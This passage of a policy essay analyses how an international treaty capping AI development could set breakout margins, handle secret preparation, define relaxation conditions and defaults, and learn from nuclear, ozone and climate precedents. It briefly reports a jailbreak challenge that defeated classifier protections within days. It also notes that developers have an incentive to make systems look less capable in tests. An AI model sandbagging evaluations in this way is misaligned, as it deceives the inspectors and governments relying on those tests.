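An agreement could also set its limits according to breakout time from the start. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It recommends permitting AI systems only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from them would need two or three years to build a dangerous one. The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to predict. Inspectors could overestimate breakout time threefold, in which case an estimate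 of three years would still leave governments a year to act, but an estimate of one year would leave them only four months.

This rule would be demanding. The essay suggests, as a gut instinct, that governments might have to destroy some of today's best AI models to comply. It also describes a useful trade-off, in which the parties could permit a more capable model if they allowed each company or government fewer chips.

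### What secret preparation does to these numbers

All these periods are based on the assumption that a state starts preparing only once the treaty's limits no longer apply to it. Japan's designers had drawn up battleships larger than their treaty allowed before it ended. An AI developer could likewise plan a training run, collect data and recruit researchers while its country was still a member, and much of this would be legal.

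A state that cheats can shorten the warning further. Suppose again that the notice period is 12 months, the leaver keeps its data centres and the others expect 15 months' warning. If the leaver secretly starts training in month 9, it finishes on the day it leaves, so its breakout time is zero and the others have only 12 months. If it starts a month before giving notice, it finishes in the second month of the notice period, and the remaining ten months are useless as a warning.

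Outsiders can also prepare secretly. A data centre that takes 12 months to build may be half finished when a member discovers it. The outsider would then be ready 9 months after the discovery, while the member, which must give 12 months' notice, would be ready after 15 months.

A state with a secret programme would usually do better to stay in the treaty and give no notice, as the Soviet Union's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention suggests. So notice periods help only against states that leave openly. To guard against the others, members need to know where the chips are before anyone gives notice.

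How many chips a state could hide is uncertain. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a little of the plan, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group calculates that a state using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain, so a treaty should not depend on the ten-year estimate.

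### What could show that the limits are no longer needed?

An expert council would be the most direct way to decide when to relax the cap. The parties could ask it, for example, to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap. Finke objects that a government may accept more risk than the council, or worry more about unemployment than extinction, and would then feel that the council was taking away its sovereignty. The parties would also have to choose the experts, and if each government appointed people who shared its views, the council would be as divided as the governments.

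Safety tests would give the parties something more definite to check. One condition could require mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, although Finke notes that many developers treat this as unachievable. Another could require researchers to identify all the concepts a system uses internally and explain its behaviour from them. A more practical condition would require a capable system that skilled testers cannot misuse.

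Finke cites an experiment, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that shows how such a test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the private test had been a relaxation condition, the parties would have raised the cap because of protections that soon failed.

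A more basic limit of testing is that inspectors can only test systems that exist, while the cap would be raised to allow more capable ones. Good results at one level are weak evidence about the next. This is a strong argument for raising the cap in small steps, with new tests at each step and a rule for lowering it if the results are bad.

Counting accidents and misuse would be easier than testing. The AI Risk Repository, a database, lists 370 incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But a company that wanted to keep its competitors under the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A year with few incidents involving permitted systems also would not show that more powerful ones were safe.

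The parties could also relax the limits once they had set up a joint project to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues tentatively list this as a condition, along with several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The list also includes a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting all of these conditions would be much better evidence of safety than meeting one, but the agreement does not list them as terms for ending it.

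The parties could easily verify that a joint project existed. The project would remove some of the pressure to race but would not make AI safe, so it would need its own relaxation conditions. Finke adds that if the condition required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out. Other governments might also hesitate to create an institution more powerful than themselves.

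A fixed term avoids these arguments, but the agreement then ends on a set date regardless of the risk. Companies could spend the last year buying chips and preparing training runs to start the day after it ends. The parties could ban such preparation, but they would then have another rule that is hard to enforce.

Tests are the best evidence among these options, but none is good enough to raise the cap automatically. The parties would still have to decide whether the results were sufficient, so the agreement has to specify how they decide and what happens if they can't.

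### What the ozone treaties did in the opposite order

Finke's main precedent for putting off the conditions is the pair of ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments were not yet sure enough to commit to specific limits, so they mainly promised to do research. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

He reverses this order for AI. The limits would apply from the start, and the parties would settle later how to relax them. His reason is that damage to the ozone layer grew slowly and fairly steadily, so governments had time for two years of research first, while AI capabilities grow exponentially and might become dangerous in that time.

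This makes sense, but it removes much of what made the ozone approach easy to accept. A government could join the 1985 convention without taking on expensive obligations, and decide about those later. Under Finke's plan, it takes them on first, without knowing what will end them. So although the ozone treaties are good evidence that states will sign an agreement with important terms missing, they are poor evidence that states will do so when the agreement already limits a profitable industry.

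The reversal also changes what governments want from the second negotiation. In 1987, a country that disliked limits had to persuade the others to leave things as they were. Under Finke's plan, the limits are already in force, so such a country wants conditions that make them easy to relax, or no agreement at all if the limits lapse without one.

### Who gains if the parties cannot agree?

At the end of Finke's five-year term, the agreement terminates unless the parties agree on something else. This may reward a party that refuses every proposal. In the following illustration, one state is eager to develop AI and the other is afraid of it. The numbers show how much each state values the possible outcomes.

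| State | Limits end | Parties accept relaxation conditions | Limits continue unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager state | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Fearful state | 0 | 3 | 5 |

If the limits end when talks fail, the eager state gets 5 by refusing and 3 by agreeing, so it refuses. The two-year extension does not help much, because the parties must also agree to it. Even if they did, the eager state could refuse again in year seven.

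Now suppose the limits continue until the parties change them. The eager state gets 0 by refusing, so it accepts reasonable conditions. But the fearful state now gets 5 by refusing, and can keep the limits forever by rejecting every proposal.

Finke would probably reply that members who all fear an AI race would not want the limits to end. In that case the eager state's 5 would fall below 3, and the state would agree. But he also expects members to differ in how seriously they take the risk, and gives this as a reason for requiring their agreement. A single relatively unworried member can therefore block both the conditions and the extension.

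Limits that continue until changed seem the better default, because a dangerous system may exist before the parties can restore a cap that lapsed too early. If they keep the cap too long, they lose some years of economic growth and medical progress, but they can still raise it later. Finke's ratings also support this default, since he ranks accuracy first and rates a fixed time limit low on it.

The fearful state's veto would still be a problem. Finke suggests that the parties could name a group of members whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. Requiring a large majority that includes the United States and China would prevent a small state from blocking everyone, although either of those two could still do so. In 1995, the NPT's parties made their treaty permanent for everyone by a majority decision. Regular votes, perhaps every two years, would at least make a government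 defend its refusal in public.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how much a default can matter. If a party complained of serious violations, the old United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. The sanctions returned in 2025. Similarly, if an AI agreement had raised a cap, a serious complaint could return it to the old level unless the members voted to keep the higher one.

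How well a continuing limit would work also depends on the exit terms. If the eager state could withdraw on four months' notice with its data centres intact, it would leave when negotiations failed, and the limit would hardly restrain it. This is another reason to combine a continuing limit with chip removal or a long notice period.

### Where uranium, pathogens and emissions are poor guides

The older treaties deal with nuclear material, pathogens and emissions, and AI differs from each in ways that affect these terms.

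Chips resemble enriched uranium because both are hard to make and possible to count. Chips are easier to control in one respect. According to *AI breakout time*, a single company makes the machines needed for advanced chips, while separate Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers make most centrifuge parts. But an AI system can help researchers build its successor, whereas a stock of uranium doesn't help anyone enrich the next kilogram. Progress towards a dangerous system may therefore speed up near the end, leaving inspectors who expected steady progress with less time than they thought.

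Deleting AI models is a weak exit duty because software is much harder to control than uranium. People can copy it perfectly and hide the copy on a small disk. Inspectors could count a departing state's chips and watch it delete its models, but they couldn't be sure that it had kept no copy. Even if the state deleted every copy of its most advanced models, its developers would be set back only to the best model that anyone can already download.

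Pathogens are closer to software in this respect, since a laboratory can regrow a large stock from one frozen sample. But the most advanced AI training is easier to detect than a biological weapons programme. A small laboratory can hold a weapons programme, while with present methods such training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for.

One country's exit from a climate agreement for a few years does limited damage, and a country that returns can cut emissions more later, so the short American absence from the Paris Agreement did little direct harm. One violation might end an AI agreement if it produced a system that nobody could control. Every government can also see from the global temperature whether climate change is getting better or worse, but AI has no equivalent measure.

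The most awkward difference is that a cap on computing power weakens by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year, because researchers find better algorithms. If this continued for Finke's five years, the same cap would permit a system that would have needed 243 times (3⁵) as much computing power at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, but Finke discusses only how to raise it.

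The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those above 10²², and leaves smaller ones unmonitored. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a developer could do in an unmonitored run what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in a little over four years. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. MIRI adds that in an emergency the agreement's technical body could change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days unless the governing council objected.

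Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. But according to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading developers use have been rare. If so, such a jump is unlikely in any single year but more likely at some point during an agreement meant to last for decades.

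Finke suggests that the parties could limit what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without human help. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit. But developers would have an incentive to make a system look less capable in tests, and no measure yet reliably withstands this.

An agreement also has to deal with knowledge that has already spread. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives an example from June 2026, when the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic said that others could already reproduce the vulnerability in question with rival systems. The article concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development. Governments would accept this more easily, but it would do little about a system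 that is dangerous before anyone uses it.

### Should a halt begin without an exit plan?

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development. The company said a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and it did not propose answers. It expected that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead.

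In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn criticised the missing answers, asking what safety research would have to achieve before development could resume and who would verify it. Without such criteria, he argued, a pause is "merely a deferral". He also thinks the nuclear comparison counts against a pause, because arms control limited the deployment of weapons and never stopped physics research.

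Hahn is right that governments need a way to decide when to resume. But a deferral would still help if safety research progressed or governments prepared for mass unemployment in the meantime, even if nobody had defined success beforehand. The NPT and the BWC have lasted for decades without ending criteria. An AI cap would be harder to sustain because most parties to those treaties never wanted the weapons, while many companies and governments badly want more capable AI and would demand to know when the cap would end.

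Some critics think the exit plan hardly matters because a pause would fail before the plan was needed. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that even if inspectors caught a violation, nobody could force a large and powerful enough state to comply. This is a serious objection to any agreement that includes the United States and China, but it applies less to smaller states, which depend on others for their chips.

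An older worry is that a pause could last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* predicted that demands for regulation would grow stronger as AI improved and might eventually include an indefinite halt. Some people would welcome that. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre's argument that humanity should never develop certain kinds of AI. If that is right, an agreement would need no relaxation condition for them.

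Supporters of a halt disagree about how long it should last. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk but might be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They would prepare for a halt of decades, which leaders could shorten if they learned that less time was enough. But they recognise that leaders might have to choose between ending the agreement and letting a secret project overtake them.

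Plan A gives more weight to that danger. It proposes that the United States and China slow down together and delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two countries would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities and stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the most gifted people. They would then use those systems, under close guard, for safety research. Astral Codex Ten defends the timetable by pointing out that arms-control agreements eventually collapse, that hidden chips become more useful every year, and that better algorithms make inspections less effective.

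Plan A therefore has a clearer path to an end than the draft by Scher and colleagues, but its timetable carries a risk. If safety research were going badly in 2038, governments that had expected superintelligence by 2040 might go ahead with it anyway. An agreement could use the date to plan work and schedule votes, but keep the limits in force until members had evidence that they could safely raise them.
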